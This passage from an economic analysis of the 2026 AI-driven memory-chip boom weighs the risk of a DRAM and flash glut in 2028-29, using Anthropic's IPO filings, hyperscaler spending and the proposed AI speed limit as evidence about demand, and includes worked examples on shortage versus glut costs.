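In an interview reported in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026), Handy predicted in November 2026 that memory prices would eventually return to their 2024 levels. If earlier cycles are a guide, he said, memory makers' gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters. Many Korean analysts worry mainly about new fabs, but Handy is more worried that the hyperscalers will slow their spending, which he estimates at roughly 40% of their revenue.

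A decline that fast has happened before. Micron's gross margin was about 40% in the quarter that ended in early September 2022 and about −33% two quarters later, partly because the company wrote down the value of unsold chips.

The size of the predicted fall is also plausible if prices return to 2024 levels. At an 80% margin, a chip that sells for 100 costs 20 to make, so its price has to drop 80% before the margin disappears. Since Samsung's memory has been selling for about 3.7 times its 2025 price, an 80% fall would take prices to about a quarter below the 2025 level.

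The new long-term agreements make such a collapse less likely. Suppose two-thirds of a company's output has a price floor at 60% of today's price, and the price of the rest falls by 80%. The average price is then about 47% of today's, and the margin is 57%. If half of the contract customers get out of their contracts and pay the market price, the margin is still 40%. Handy's scenario would occur only if most of the contracts failed or their floors were much lower than 60%.

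Chip sales can fall even while AI use is growing quickly. If data centres hold 100 units of AI chips and expand by 50% in a year, they buy 50 new units. If growth slows to 25% the next year, they buy only 37.5, a drop of a quarter.

Frequent replacement makes the fall in purchases smaller. If owners also replace a fifth of their chips each year, total purchases fall only from 70 to 67.5, but a manufacturer that expected growth to stay at 50% would have prepared to sell 105. Carpinelli and colleagues list short reinvestment cycles among the medium-term risks to the economy, but these cycles also give chip makers some protection, provided that data centres earn enough to pay for the replacements.

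### A glut in 2028 or 2029

Forecasts of oversupply rest mostly on when new buildings will open. In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that by July 2026 investors were already asking whether record spending would return DRAM to a glut. In *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, Castellano (2026) expects capacity from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to arrive together in 2028 and 2029.

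Castellano's main example is a packaging plant that Samsung plans to open at its Onyang site in June 2028. The plant will stack HBM but make no wafers, so it can't create a general DRAM glut by itself. It could keep ordinary memory scarce for longer by drawing more wafers into HBM. But a glut could follow if HBM demand falls short of expectations and all three companies switch their wafers back to ordinary memory.

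A Korean newspaper column in October predicted fierce price competition in 2029, citing a Seoul National University professor and the head of the country's chip industry association. *Minnesjättarna rasar* (Colliander, 2026), drawing on CNBC's coverage, reported that other analysts had not backed that forecast. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM prices to fall by about 23% in 2028 but to remain roughly 3.3 times as high as in 2025. If costs didn't change, margins at that price would stay close to 80%. Handy and Counterpoint both expect a downturn, but a company that built capacity for one forecast would have badly misjudged how much it needed if the other proved correct.

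The flash storage market may be the first to weaken. According to 권, TrendForce expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for every kind of flash to fall from the second quarter. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, partly because they can't get enough AI processors to go with the storage, so a shortage of processors can lead to a surplus of flash. If TrendForce is right, Kioxia's modest budget will soon look wise, whatever the company's motive.

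Analysts still disagree about 2027. KB Securities expected DRAM demand to grow by 25% and supply by 18%, and flash prices to average 30% more than in 2026 (Choi, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook*). TrendForce expects flash revenue and the number of bits supplied to grow at about the same rate, which implies hardly any rise in the average price.

Samsung's shares fell by about 33% and SK hynix's by about 34% in the three months to 20 November. In seven trading days in October alone, they fell by 23.9% and 31.5%, according to *Samsung, SK hynix sell-off excessive as memory outlook stays strong* (Lee, 2026). Analysts quoted there blamed a lack of buyers and pointed out that profit forecasts were still rising. Share prices reflect interest rates and investors' nervousness as well as expected sales, so the falls are weak evidence about demand for chips in 2029,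 but they do show that many investors no longer expect current profits to last.

### How durable AI demand is

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares in November 2026, which provided better evidence of what AI customers pay. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reported sales at an annual rate of $81 billion by November. These figures are strong evidence that customers are paying for AI.

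The same accounts show how much depends on further growth. Anthropic has spending commitments of nearly $900 billion, about eleven years of revenue at the November rate. According to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), the company's losses increased along with its sales. The company also warned that growth might slow sharply.

Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Part of the hyperscalers' demand for chips therefore depends on whether a young company can pay them. Some of Anthropic's money comes from its suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion in the share sale, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That is more than a third of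 the $68.5 billion the sale was expected to raise.

The hyperscalers all plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. But their shareholders have become less patient. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in October after missing analysts' forecasts, even though its cloud business had grown. Over the previous year, Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Both companies can borrow, but they can't keep increasing spending at this rate for many years unless revenue catches up.

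Efficiency gains also make demand for chips uncertain. Meta expects its Muse agent to cost less than a tenth as much to run within a year. Demand for chips to run Muse would then fall unless people used it more than ten times as much. AI use has usually grown a lot as AI got cheaper, but a chip maker planning for 2030 can't be sure this will continue.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review by Wang and Chen (2026), concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. It finds the biggest risks among privately held model developers, speculative data-centre projects and companies with thin profits, while the large hardware suppliers have real earnings. This is only partly reassuring for chip makers, because some of those earnings come from the riskier companies' spending.

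Chip makers also face the risk that AI companies will choose to slow down, or that governments will make them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. On the next trading day, chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $500 billion in market value, according to *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元* (樊, 2026). OpenAI had also ruled out selling shares that year, so the proposal wasn't the only cause.

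*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea and that even Amodei conceded the United States and China might be unable to agree on a limit they could verify. Market watchers quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) expected little lasting effect on chip makers. One reason is that running existing models takes a lot of computing power, and a pause in training new ones wouldn't stop that. But a pause could still slow the growth in chip purchases, which would hurt a manufacturer that had built for faster growth. Such a political decision is also hard to insure against, because it would affect every AI customer at once.

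### What a shortage costs and what a glut costs

Ordinary buyers are already paying for the memory shortage. At the open-market prices 권 gives for late November 2026, the eight DRAM chips in a PC with 16 gigabytes of memory would cost about $480, up from around $40 at the start of 2025. Large PC makers buy under contract and may pay less, but they can't absorb an increase this large. Cheap phones are affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Hively (2026) reported in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that graphics cards have also become much more expensive.

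Much of what buyers lose in a shortage goes to the manufacturers as profit. In the earlier three-firm example, where the price is 130 minus the number of chips sold and a chip costs 40 to make, the right capacity for the industry is 90. The table shows what happens if the industry builds 30 less or 30 more than that.

| | Buyers | Manufacturers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 chips, price 70 | Lose 2,250 | Gain 1,800 | Lose 450 |
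| 120 chips, price 10 | Gain 3,150 | Lose 3,600 | Lose 450 |

A shortage and a glut of the same size cost society the same amount here, though each brings a large loss to one side and a large gain to the other. This helps explain why customers and manufacturers can reach opposite conclusions about the same fab. The costs are equal because the demand curve is assumed to be a straight line. The extreme memory prices of 2026 suggest that many buyers need the first chips much more urgently than the last ones, in which case a shortage does more harm than a glut of the same size.

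Timing is another reason to build more, because an idle fab can still be useful in the next upturn, but chip makers can't later recover sales they lost to shortages in 2026. However, a severe glut can cause the next shortage.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

A shortage doesn't prove that a manufacturer was too cautious. In the newsvendor example, a company that builds the profit-maximizing amount, 124 units, still runs short 44% of the time, while an overly cautious company that builds only 100 runs short 75% of the time. If the two kinds of company were considered equally likely at first, one shortage would raise the probability that the company was too cautious from 50% to about 63%.

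The shortages of 2025, 2026 and 2027 are little more evidence of underinvestment than a single shortage would be, because all three largely result from the same AI boom, which exceeded nearly every forecast. It would be more useful to know what managers believed when they set their budgets, and whether they built as much as those beliefs justified.

A glut in 2029 would be equally poor evidence that manufacturers were right to hold back in 2024. SK hynix made far more operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 than it invested in 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. An extra memory fab that ran for even one year at that quarter's prices might have paid for itself before the glut began. A fab approved in 2026 won't have that advantage, because it will earn most of its money after 2029.
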